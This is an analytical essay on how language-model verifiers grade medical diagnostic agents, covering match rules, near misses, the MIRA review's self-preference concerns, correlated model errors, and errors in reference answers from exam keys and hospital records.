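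The chest-pain benchmark by Wu and colleagues is modelled on SDBench and has the same cut-off, but its verifier's prompt allows "a reasonably more/less specific term for the same entity". "Aortic dissection" would probably pass as a less specific term. The penalty for confusing sub-types applies if the doctor agent names the wrong one, such as type B.

A rule that requires identical text leads to the opposite error. It would reject a second invented answer, "dissection of the ascending aorta", even though this answer means the same as the reference for any decision about surgery, because a type A dissection is by definition one that involves the ascending aorta.

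| Match rule | "Aortic dissection" | "Dissection of the ascending aorta" |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Fail | Fail |
| Broader category accepted | Pass | Pass |
| SDBench's rubric | 3, fail | 5, pass |
| Chest-pain rubric | Pass | Pass |

Requiring identical text means that a harmless synonym is marked wrong. If a broader category is accepted, an answer can be marked correct even though it omits the detail that decides whether to call a surgeon. SDBench's rubric is the only one in the table that distinguishes the synonym from the incomplete answer, if the Judge applies it as written.

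The danger of leaving out the type of aortic dissection depends on what the doctor agent could have known. Gaber and colleagues gave their models a description of the patient's symptoms, some personal information and, in half of the tests, the first vital signs. Nobody can reliably tell type A from type B on that basis, so requiring the type would penalise the models for lacking evidence they were never given. "Aortic dissection" is an excellent answer there because it would send the patient for a scan that would show the type. In SDBench, the doctor agent can order the scan itself, so if it leaves out the type, it has either failed to report an important result or stopped too early, without ordering the scan.

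Naming the wrong type of aortic dissection is worse than naming no type. A clinician who reads "aortic dissection" still has to find out which type it is, while one who reads "type B" has a reason not to call the surgeon. SDBench would give both answers a 3, but a safety scale should probably score the wrong type lower.

### Lists, ruled-out diseases and past illnesses

Doctors and language models often list several possible diagnoses, so a verifier needs a rule for judging a list that contains the right answer among wrong ones.

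The rule for counting matches can change a score by more than ten points. In the study by Gaber and colleagues, the same answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.3% when each predicted diagnosis counted separately and 82.1% when one match anywhere in the list was enough. The second figure is relevant if a clinician will read the list and investigate every item, but the rule behind it is far too lenient for a system that acts on its first choice. That rule also rewards a doctor agent for listing more diseases, because each addition is another chance of a match and a wrong one doesn't lower the score.

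Other benchmarks discourage this in different ways:

| | SDBench | Chest-pain benchmark | MedRoundsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease first, with extra diagnoses | 3 if an extra one is unrelated, so it fails | Usually 4 or 5, so it passes | Passes |
| Right disease listed only as secondary | No specific rule | 3, fails | Fails |
| Several candidates, none chosen | No specific rule | No specific rule | Fails |
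| Right disease mentioned only as ruled out or as past history | No specific rule | No specific rule | Fails |

*MedRoundsQA* has the clearest rules for a final answer. They reject a disease that the doctor agent has ruled out, "appendicitis vs. gastroenteritis" because the agent hasn't committed to either, and "history of asthma" because it describes the past. A capable language model would probably handle the negations without being told, but an explicit rule makes it easier for a reviewer to say that a verdict was a mistake.

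SDBench seems to penalize extra diagnoses too harshly in some cases. An older person can have both pneumonia and heart failure, and a doctor agent that reports both may have given the more useful answer. If the journal's reference names only the pneumonia, the Judge has to decide whether the heart failure is unrelated. The case file can help here too, because it may show that the patient had both.

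Wu and colleagues had the reverse problem. Their reference answers come from hospital discharge records, which list everything doctors treated during the stay. The verifier therefore first picks out the entry that explains the chest pain, then grades the doctor agent's list against it. In one example, the record lists a heart attack and an *E. coli* bloodstream infection. The doctor agent names the heart attack but not the infection, and gets a 5.

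This is fair to the doctor agent, because the infection may have developed or come to light days after the patient left the emergency department. But it also means that an agent can score 5 despite missing a bloodstream infection, which can kill if untreated. Anyone who cites the result should say that the agent found the cause of the chest pain, not that it diagnosed the patient correctly.

Lists also make it harder to check the verifier. The manual review of *EarlyDx* compared only the number of matching diagnoses in each case, so if the verifier accepted one wrong pair and missed one right pair in the same case, the errors would cancel out and the review would not detect them.

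### Near misses

Partly correct answers are the hardest to grade, and Wu and colleagues measured how their verifier handled them. An emergency physician with 12 years of experience scored 400 diagnoses from one doctor agent on the five-point scale, without seeing the verifier's scores.

The physician gave 55 of the diagnoses a score of 3, meaning that they were close but not good enough to pass. The final version of the verifier gave only nine of these a 3. It gave 29 a 1 or 2, which is still a fail, and 17 a 4 or 5, which is a pass. Its false-pass rate on near misses was therefore 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 45%. This estimate comes from one physician, one verifier and one doctor agent, but AgentClinic and SDBench both lack one like it. It also suggests that the 20% rate assumed for near misses in the AgentClinic example was, if anything, too low.

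These borderline cases have a large effect on the overall score. The doctor agent was correct in 58.5% of cases when the physician graded it, 46.0% with an earlier version of the verifier, and 54.8% with the final version. All three graded the same 400 answers, so the choice of grader alone changed the score by up to 12.5 points.

The benchmark's second measure, the rate of dangerous misses, was much more stable across graders. Wu and colleagues define a dangerous miss as a score of 1 or 2 in a patient with a time-critical disease, such as a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism or an aortic dissection. The rate was 29.5%, 28.1% and 27.3% with the three graders. A diagnosis of heartburn in a patient with a pulmonary embolism is wrong under any sensible rule, so the measure depends less on how the verifier treats the middle of the scale. This looks like the better number to report for a claim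 about safety.

However, the measure has a gap. If a patient has a type A dissection and the doctor agent answers "type B", the rule on sub-types gives a 3, so the answer fails but doesn't count as a dangerous miss. The rule on wrong diagnoses that change the treatment would give it a 1, and the verifier has to choose between the two. Few results in the benchmark depend on this choice, since only seven of the 139 time-critical patients had a dissection, but a hospital that wanted to use the measure would need to decide which rule applies.

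The improvement from 46.0% to 54.8% is also weaker evidence for the new rubric than it appears. Wu and colleagues changed both the rubric's wording and the model that applied it, so it's unclear which change helped. They then measured the new version on the same 400 diagnoses they had used to revise it. And although the final verifier agreed exactly with the physician more often and its average score moved closer to the physician's, the share of diagnoses on which the two differed by two points or more rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

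*MedRoundsQA* used a sounder procedure. Three resident physicians labelled 300 dialogues, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The researchers used 100 of these to write the verifier's instructions, froze the wording and then tested it on the other 200. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on about 88% to 90% of diagnoses, with a kappa of roughly 0.70 to 0.80. The raw agreement is lower than SDBench's figure of about 95%, but I expect it to drop less on new answers. The researchers did not adjust the instructions to fit the test dialogues, and the majority verdict of three physicians is less likely to reflect one physician's quirks.

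### Mapping diagnoses to a medical vocabulary

A standard vocabulary could take part of this decision away from the model. SNOMED CT, an international collection of clinical terms, groups synonyms under one concept and links each concept to broader ones. A program could look up the concepts for the doctor agent's answer and the reference answer, then compare them. It would accept listed synonyms every time, and a reviewer could trace any verdict to an entry in the vocabulary.

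The first difficulty is that a vocabulary may not cover every diagnosis. After merging common abbreviations and spellings, Wu and colleagues still had 3,389 different primary diagnoses across about 9,000 emergency visits, and the 30 most common accounted for only 39.9% of the visits. Some diagnoses also combine more than one condition. The newborn in SDBench had "neonatal hypoglycaemia due to a biologically active teratoma", which a vocabulary may only be able to represent as two concepts and a causal link between them. A doctor agent that found the low blood sugar but not the tumour would match one of the two concepts.

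Some vocabularies also lack distinctions that matter. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 has a single code, I71.0, for a dissection of any part of the aorta, so type A and type B count as identical. The US edition added separate codes for the ascending aorta in October 2022. ICD-10's predecessor, ICD-9, classified many heart attacks by their location in the heart muscle. Those codes don't separate heart attacks that usually need an artery reopened immediately from those for which this can often wait, so Wu and colleagues had to put cases with those codes in a separate group.

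Whatever does the mapping can also pick the wrong entry, as with the codes in *ClinVerse*. To estimate costs, Nori and colleagues had a language model translate the doctor agents' test orders into standard billing codes, and it found a code for more than 98% of them. This is good coverage, but it doesn't measure how many of the codes were right, and test names are usually less ambiguous than diagnoses.

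Wu and colleagues tried a crude version of the idea. They used keywords to sort both diagnoses into broad disease categories, then checked whether the categories matched. The results correlated with the physician's scores at 0.41 at most, compared with 0.53 for the best measure of shared words and 0.74 for the language model. Detailed concepts would surely do better, but the test shows how much information is lost by using broad categories.

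Even a complete vocabulary would not solve the central problem of deciding how much difference in wording to accept. The vocabulary records "pneumonia" as a broader term for "community-acquired pneumonia", just as it records "aortic dissection" as a broader term for "type A aortic dissection". A physician may accept the first pair as a match but not the second, because only the second difference decides whether the patient needs an operation.

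A vocabulary is therefore most useful for synonyms, where a fixed rule can replace the model's judgement. For specificity, physicians could list in advance the distinctions that change treatment, starting with the time-critical diseases. This would be manageable, since Wu and colleagues list only five such diseases. The verifier would still have to grade everything else. Physicians could concentrate on the answers it scores 3 or 4, but they would then overlook any near miss that it had wrongly scored 5.

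## MIRA: can a model fairly grade a related model?

Microsoft's Judge ran on OpenAI's o3, and so did one of the doctor agents it graded. A similar overlap came up when *Nature* reviewed MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an autonomous hospital agent whose evaluators came from its own model family. The journal published the exchange between the referees and the developers, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues. Their paper, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), reports that MIRA diagnosed emergency patients more accurately than two groups of physicians.

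### How MIRA works and who scored it

MIRA works in an isolated copy of a hospital record system. It starts with a simulated patient's main symptom, questions the patient, and then uses 11 tools to order tests, prescribe drugs, book operations and admit the patient. GPT-4o runs the consultation and o1-preview plans the next steps. Both are OpenAI models from 2024, well behind current ones. The 574 cases are real admissions from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database that AgentClinic also uses. Each case has one of eight main diagnoses, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pulmonary embolism.

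MIRA found the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of the cases. Physicians worked through 311 of them with the same tools and simulated patient. MIRA scored 87.8% on these cases, four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%, and a second group of four residents and two specialists scored 71.1%.

Models did part of the scoring:

| Result | How the team scored it |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A model compared it with the hospital's discharge diagnosis |
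| Operations and other procedures | Code matched identical entries, and a model decided which others were equivalent |
| Drugs taken before admission | A model put the entries into a standard form, and code compared them |
| Adherence to guidelines | A model compared the prescriptions with a summary of the guideline |
| Choice of tests | Code compared the orders with the hospital record |
| Safety of prescriptions | A physician reviewed a sample of 56 patients |

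The diagnosis evaluator is a verifier in the usual sense, given the recorded diagnosis, the answer and a short matching criterion such as "appendicitis". It is prompted to rely mostly on the criterion, so a perforated appendix and simple appendicitis count as the same disease. The guideline evaluator has a harder job because it has the guideline and the patient's diagnosis, but no list of correct prescriptions for that patient.

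### The referee's objection

In the *Peer Review File*, which calls MIRA by its earlier name, AIDOC, one referee pointed out that at least five GPT-4o evaluators had produced the headline results and that the agent ran on the same model family. The referee warned of "style-matching bias", in which a model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own phrasing and reasoning. The manuscript reported a human audit only for the diagnosis evaluator. The referee asked the team either to have board-certified clinicians rescore 10% to 20% of the medication, procedure and guideline cases, or to repeat the scoring with another company's model, such as Claude.

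The team chose the clinicians, and a board-certified physician checked a sample from every step that had used a model. In its reply to the referee, the team reported high agreement and no sign that the errors favoured either side. It also recruited the four board-certified physicians as a new comparison group and began to count unnecessary procedures against the agent. The referee was satisfied with the validation and in the next round even suggested running the evaluators on several thousand more cases, but the team declined.

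The same referee found a distortion that didn't depend on any model's preferences. MIRA's instructions required it to list every drug a patient was already taking, but some physicians wrote "continue home meds", as they would at work. The original scoring rule counted this shorthand as zero matches, and MIRA beat the first group of physicians by 94.6% to 5.1%. After the team gave credit for the shorthand, the new group of board-certified physicians differed from the hospital record in only 11.5% of decisions. A fixed scoring rule can therefore favour an AI system's format far more strongly than a biased evaluator is likely to.

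### What the physician found

The physician graded 200 diagnoses without knowing whether each came from MIRA or a person, and agreed with the evaluator on 193 of them, or 96.5%. Most of the disagreements were over the level of detail. One answer, for example, was "possible lung infection or tumor progression" where the reference was pneumonia. The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* gives separate error rates for the two sources, which are enough to reconstruct the counts:

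| | MIRA's diagnoses | Physicians' diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 58 | 55 |
| Both fail | 41 | 39 |
| False passes | 2 | 1 |
| False fails | 3 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.96 |

This is a much better test of false passes than Microsoft's, because it includes 43 wrong AI answers instead of four or five. MIRA was wrong in about 11% of all cases but 41% of this sample, so the sample must have over-represented its errors, which makes false passes easier to measure. The evaluator passed two of the 43 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 4.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.6% to 16%).

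These numbers make favouritism a poor explanation for MIRA's lead in diagnosis. Even if the evaluator passed 16% of MIRA's wrong answers and made no other mistakes, MIRA's true accuracy on the shared cases would be about 85.5%, still well above the physicians' 78.1%. Correcting both scores for the error rates in the table widens the lead, to roughly 92% against 79%. There are other reasons to doubt the comparison. The physicians had to work through an unfamiliar interface, and Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the hospital database in training.

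The checks on the other evaluators vary in quality. For procedures, the team reports perfect agreement, but the supporting table has only 17 comparisons and records matches only as exact or similar. The referee worried that the evaluator might accept matches it should have rejected, and the table has no category for those. The guideline check is more informative. The physician and the evaluator agreed on 242 of 256 judgements (94.5%), and the evaluator passed eight of the 93 that the physician considered non-adherent. MIRA's average adherence was 35 percentage points higher than the board-certified physicians', a gap too large for error rates like these to produce.

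### Why 37 patients settle so little

Ferber and colleagues also tested directly for bias. For 37 patients with one diagnosis from MIRA and one from a physician, they checked whether the evaluator made more mistakes when grading one source than the other. They reported no evidence of asymmetry (p = 1.00).

The test used, McNemar's exact test, counts only patients for whom the evaluator was right about one answer and wrong about the other. There were three such patients among the 37, and the evaluator was right about both answers for the other 34. It was wrong about MIRA's answer for two of the three and about the physician's for one. Three patients are too few for this test to show bias. An unbiased evaluator would be equally likely to make either mistake, so even if all three mistakes had been on the same side, the p-value would have been 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. At least six such patients,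 all with the mistake on the same side, are needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A large bias could easily go unnoticed in a test this small. If the evaluator misjudged 10% of MIRA's diagnoses and 2% of the physicians', and these errors were independent, a test with 37 patients would detect the difference only about 9% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 150 patients. Ferber and colleagues mention that the small number of disagreements might limit the test's power.

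The test also counts mistakes without separating them by direction, and adding more patients would not fix this. If an evaluator passed five wrong answers from MIRA and failed five correct answers from physicians, the test would show perfect balance, with five mistakes on each side, even though all ten helped MIRA. False passes and false fails have to be compared separately, as in the table of 200 diagnoses.

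### A preference for familiar answers

The referee's concern combines two problems. An evaluator may pass a wrong answer because it favors the answer's writing style, or because it makes the same medical error itself. Reducing every answer to a bare diagnosis would help with the style preference but not with the shared error.

The largest medical test of such preferences is by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in shuffled order and without names. The main measure, for one answer, is

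$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank from the seven other models and $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its author puts it second, $D$ is 2. Because the answer is the same in both terms, a good answer doesn't look like bias.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria made little difference (1.26 places). Showing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so brand recognition alone does not explain the preference. In simulated consultations the preference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

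Presentation probably explains part of this. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after allowing for who wrote it. But the same mistake in both answering and ranking could also produce this pattern. A model that is wrong about a drug dose would give that dose in its answer and then rate it as correct when ranking. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so it isn't yet clear whether models ranked their own answers more accurately than their competitors did.

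This result also applies only partly to verifiers. The models had no reference answers and were ranking good answers against one another, where a small preference can change the order. A verifier judges each answer separately. When the same models scored answers from 0 to 5, the pattern was less consistent. Four scored their own answers clearly higher than the other models did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower than the others did, perhaps because it is a strict grader, but it still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

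MIRA's evaluators and agent came from the same model family but were not necessarily the same model. Ansari and colleagues found a preference of 1.27 places within families, but this average includes each model's preference for itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes the judge's own answers and reports a ratio that is above 1 when a judge gives related models too much credit. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the ratios for seven open models ranged from 0.72 to 1.22. Two Llama models were harsher on related models, while a small Gemma model was the most lenient. A family connection is therefore a reason to check an evaluator for bias, but it isn't enough to predict whether the evaluator will be too lenient or too harsh.

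### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions separate the two problems well, because a one-letter answer has no style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to such questions as the key for grading other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

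The medical evidence on shared mistakes is more limited than the general evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests the closest possible relatives, eight samples from one small model, Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 746 US medical licensing questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the result shows how little assurance a model's agreement with itself can provide.

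*Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* (2025) compares different developers' models on Chinese medical exams. Six models all failed the same 16 questions. They all chose the same wrong answer on three of these and differed on the other 13. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, since six models choosing at random among three wrong options would all coincide less than once in 200 questions.

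The larger studies are not specifically medical. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to general exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The link with accuracy matters more for safety, because it suggests that the overlap may grow as models improve. Because of this overlap, the referee's other suggestion, rescoring MIRA with Claude, would have been a good test for a preference for OpenAI's style but a weaker one for mistakes that Claude and OpenAI's models share.

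Asking many models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Physicians make more useful second readers, at least in part. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) reports that when a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases. One extra reader therefore helps, but a physician working alone from the same written case would still miss around two thirds of the diagnoses the model missed, perhaps because some cases are hard for everyone.

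### What overlap does to a second check

Suppose a doctor agent is wrong in 10% of cases, and a second model reviews every diagnosis without a reference answer. The share of cases left wrong and undetected is

$$u = e \times m$$

where $e$ is the doctor agent's error rate and $m$ is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. For 1,000 patients:

| | Reviewer misses 10% of the errors | Reviewer misses half of the errors |
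|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong and undetected | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) |

A developer who expects the 1% is assuming that the reviewer misses 10% of this doctor agent's errors, as it does with errors in general. If the two models tend to fail on the same cases, the reviewer could miss 50% of the doctor agent's errors, and the review would remove only half of them instead of nine tenths.

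The reviewer's own accuracy doesn't show how many of the doctor agent's errors it misses. Suppose the reviewer makes its own diagnosis, is also wrong in 10% of all cases, and passes the doctor agent's answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44, both are wrong in 5%. The reviewer is 90% accurate either way. A test that uses artificial errors or another model's errors could also give the wrong miss rate, so the test has to use a sample of this doctor agent's real mistakes.

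None of the studies above measures $m$ for a medical reviewer. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often both are wrong. If a reviewer got half of the doctor agent's wrong cases wrong too, and chose the same answer in 60% of those, it would endorse 30% of the errors. With the doctor agent wrong in 10% of cases, 3% of all cases would be wrong and undetected.

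One way to reduce the overlap is to give the reviewer evidence that the first model didn't use. Wang and colleagues tried this on their unanimous answers by retrieving documents with evidence against each one and asking the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. The extra evidence helped distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, but most of the wrong answers didn't change.

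### What a correct reference changes

A correct reference answer lets the verifier catch mistakes that it might have made itself. If the doctor agent diagnoses heartburn and the reference answer is pulmonary embolism, the verifier only has to know that these are different diseases. It doesn't need to recognise an embolism from the symptoms, so it would still catch the mistake even if both models were equally bad at diagnosing embolisms.

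MIRA's results are consistent with this. The evaluator was from the same model family as the agent, yet it rejected 41 of the 43 wrong diagnoses. These comparisons were fairly easy, because the matching criterion named one of only eight diseases.

Some dependence remains because comparing a diagnosis with the reference answer takes medical knowledge. If both models wrongly treat two conditions as variants of one disease, the doctor agent may confuse them and the verifier may accept the answer as a match. The risk is greatest for near misses, where the wording is similar but the treatments differ greatly. Style can still affect the grade if the verifier sees the doctor agent's reasoning, and a verifier may rely on its own medical knowledge instead of the reference answer.

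The reference also has to be independent of the models. In the judging experiment by Kim and colleagues, the judge's own answers served as the answer key, so every mistake it shared with another model counted as correct. A benchmark could have part of the same problem if a related model wrote its reference answers, or if the clinicians who wrote them had accepted a model's suggestions. MIRA's references are safer in this respect because they come from admissions between 2008 and 2019, before clinicians had such models to consult. A physician also reviewed the evidence in 90 of the cases and confirmed the recorded diagnosis in every one.

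## Wrong reference answers: exam keys, hospital records and a swapped-answer experiment

Some reference answers are wrong. One question in MedExQA, a set of medical exam questions, asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key gives the ninth, which serves taste and swallowing, but the fifth controls the chewing muscles. Medical students found the error while screening questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) and removed the item. If it had stayed in, a verifier following the key would have failed every doctor agent that answered correctly.

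### Errors in exam keys

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports the most thorough check of an exam key. A Google team recruited at least three US physicians for each of the 1,273 test questions in MedQA, the collection of licensing-exam questions on which AgentClinic's main cases are based. The physicians answered each question, judged the key's answer and noted any missing information. The team then repeatedly drew committees of three raters per question and counted a question as faulty only if the whole committee agreed. By this rule, 2.9% of the questions probably had a wrong answer in the key, 3.8% lacked something needed to answer them, such as a figure or a laboratory result, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer.

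The 2.9% is a cautious estimate because it requires unanimity. When the team accepted a majority vote instead, it removed up to 20.9% of questions as uncertain. The score of Google's model rose only slightly, from 91.1% to 91.8% under the unanimous rule and to 92.9% under the majority rule.

An answer key isn't necessarily wrong when clinicians disagree with it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had clinicians answer 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. When the clinicians also contradicted the key, the researchers could not tell whether the key was wrong, the question was hard, or the clinicians had followed British practice where the exam assumed American. Other faults are easier to recognise. A physician who reviewed samples from four exam sets for *Medmarks* (2026) found a MedQA question that depends on a missing electrocardiogram, and a dental question whose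 four options were just the letters A to D.

An easier way to find bad keys is to look for questions that every model gets wrong. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four exam sets, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 107 keys and labelled 65 of them wrong, outdated or open to dispute, including 18 it labelled plainly wrong. It flagged none of 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. No clinician has confirmed these verdicts, and models often share mistakes, so the 65 are candidates for review.

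This method also misses many bad keys. In MedQA, only 12 questions (0.9%) were missed by all twelve models. If the physicians were right that 2.9% of the keys are wrong, about 37 questions have faulty keys, and on at least 25 of them some model gave the faulty key's answer. A weak model could have done this by luck, or a model could have memorised the key.

These errors may not matter much for comparing models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed 125 disputed questions, the ranking of the twelve models didn't change.

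### Reference answers that software wrote

Error rates can be much higher when a model or program produces the reference answers. In MedCalc-Bench, models calculate medical scores, such as a patient's bleeding risk, from a written case. Its developers had GPT-4 extract the relevant details from each case and used scripts to calculate the answer. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. At least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the case. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case, and in another the script for a coma scale counted the same finding twice.

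Three physicians then worked out 50 of the answers themselves. They agreed with the recalculated answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. Ye and colleagues chose these 50 from the cases where the two sets of answers differed most, so the original key's 80% error rate in this sample is higher than its overall rate. The errors were still common enough to distort published results. Four leading models from early 2026 scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones.

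*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) reports an even higher rate for questions about real hospital notes. Software generated most of the reference answers from the notes of 43 patients, and a physician made 54 corrections. Stinard, an emergency physician, reviewed 120 of the questions and judged 56% of their reference answers defective. Eight of the benchmark's 400 answers attributed to the patient a disease that the notes listed under family history. The 56% is one person's judgement, and Stinard also built the benchmark, but even half that rate would make a verifier's verdicts on these questions nearly useless.

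### Errors in recorded diagnoses

A diagnosis in a hospital record is the conclusion of the clinicians who treated the patient, and an autopsy is one of the few independent checks on it. Pathologists commonly grade differences between the recorded diagnosis and the autopsy findings using the Goldman classes, which *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* sets out. A class I error is a missed major diagnosis whose detection would have changed the patient's management and might have affected survival. A class II error is also a missed major diagnosis, but detecting it would not have changed treatment.

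*Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* cites a 2003 meta-analysis by Shojania and colleagues of 53 autopsy studies from 1966 to 2002. The median study found major errors in 23.5% of autopsies and class I errors in 9.0%, but the rate of major errors ranged from 4.1% to 49.8%. The paper's Berlin team also examined 1,800 cases of its own. Error rates in those cases had fallen since 1988 but were still 27.1% for major errors and 10.7% for class I errors in 2008. *Post-surgical Autopsy Findings*, a review of deaths after surgery, lists internal bleeding, pulmonary embolism and sepsis among the diagnoses doctors missed.

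These rates probably overstate how often a discharge diagnosis is wrong. All the patients died, and doctors or families may be more likely to want an autopsy when the cause of death is unclear. Few patients now have one. In Germany, the autopsy rate fell from almost 60% in the 1960s to about 10% in 2000–2003, according to *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy*. A missed major diagnosis also doesn't always make the recorded one wrong, because a patient can have both the recorded pneumonia and an embolism that nobody found.

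*Factors associated with misdiagnosis* found major errors in 30% of 289 autopsies, or about 87 patients. Those autopsies covered only 14% of the 2,076 patients who died during the study. If none of the others had a major error, the rate among all who died would be about 4%, which is a rough lower limit.

Reviewing the record gives a more favourable picture. The physician who checked 90 of MIRA's reference diagnoses confirmed every one, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. But unlike an autopsy, a review of the same record can't find a disease that nobody tested for. Nobody seems to have measured the error rate for patients who go home alive, and they make up most of the cases in hospital benchmarks.

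### What verifiers do with a false reference

If a verifier learned the correct answer in training, a false reference contradicts what it learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested how models handle this conflict in *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026). They used 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families as verifiers and drew general questions from four sets. About 1,000 questions each came from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, which covers science, and about 450 came from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

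For each question, Lee and colleagues kept the original reference and created a false one. In a random swap, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same set. For example, the false reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan". In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as Iceland being made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They kept only false references that conflicted with what the verifiers had learned in training.

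GPT-4o then wrote a sentence giving the original answer and another giving the false one. With two references and two answers, each question produced four pairs. The verifier should pass an answer that matches the reference in front of it and fail one that doesn't, whichever is true. Its accuracy with one kind of reference is

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{P + F}{2N}$$

Here $P$ is the number of matching answers that the verifier passes, $F$ is the number of non-matching answers that it fails, and $N$ is the number of questions, each with one matching and one non-matching answer. The formula measures how consistently the verifier follows the reference, not whether its verdicts are medically or scientifically true. A verifier that failed every answer would score 50%.

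On the science questions, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1% for GPT-4o and from 99.4% to 98.1% for GPT-5. The plausible swaps are the better guide for medicine, because a wrong exam key usually gives one of the other options and a wrong discharge diagnosis is usually a disease that seemed to fit.

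Lee and colleagues conclude that verifiers rely on their own knowledge over the reference. Their best evidence is a further test that replaced the original key with the verifier's own answer, on questions where the two differed. The loss of accuracy then nearly disappeared, so the verifiers could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. The loss was larger when the false reference named a famous person and when the question was about a fact that never changes. If this carries over to medicine, verifiers would be more likely to override a false reference on basic anatomy than on a guideline from last year.

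The separate results for each pair complicate this account. They also matter more for safety than the combined accuracy does:

| Verifier, given a false reference on science questions | Passes the false answer: random swap | Passes the false answer: plausible swap | Passes the true answer: random swap | Passes the true answer: plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that always follows the reference | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
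| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 60.5% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 97.3% | 76.9% | 59.2% |

After a random swap, GPT-4o failed most answers of both kinds, as if an answer had to fit both the reference and what the model had learned. If it had replaced the reference with its own knowledge, it would have passed the true answers. Qwen-2.5-72B passed most of the true answers, but it was lenient in general and passed about 31% of the plausible false answers even with the correct reference.

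Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference answers, but models that reason before answering did much better. Random swaps on the science questions lowered the score of the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B by 49.3 points and that of the reasoning version by 13.8.

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o, which helped only to a limited extent. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, while showing it worked examples left the loss almost unchanged at 49.2. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8, and taking a majority vote over several attempts reduced it further to 11.8. Lee and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 random-swap cases where the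 step-by-step prompt had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to argue against the reference.

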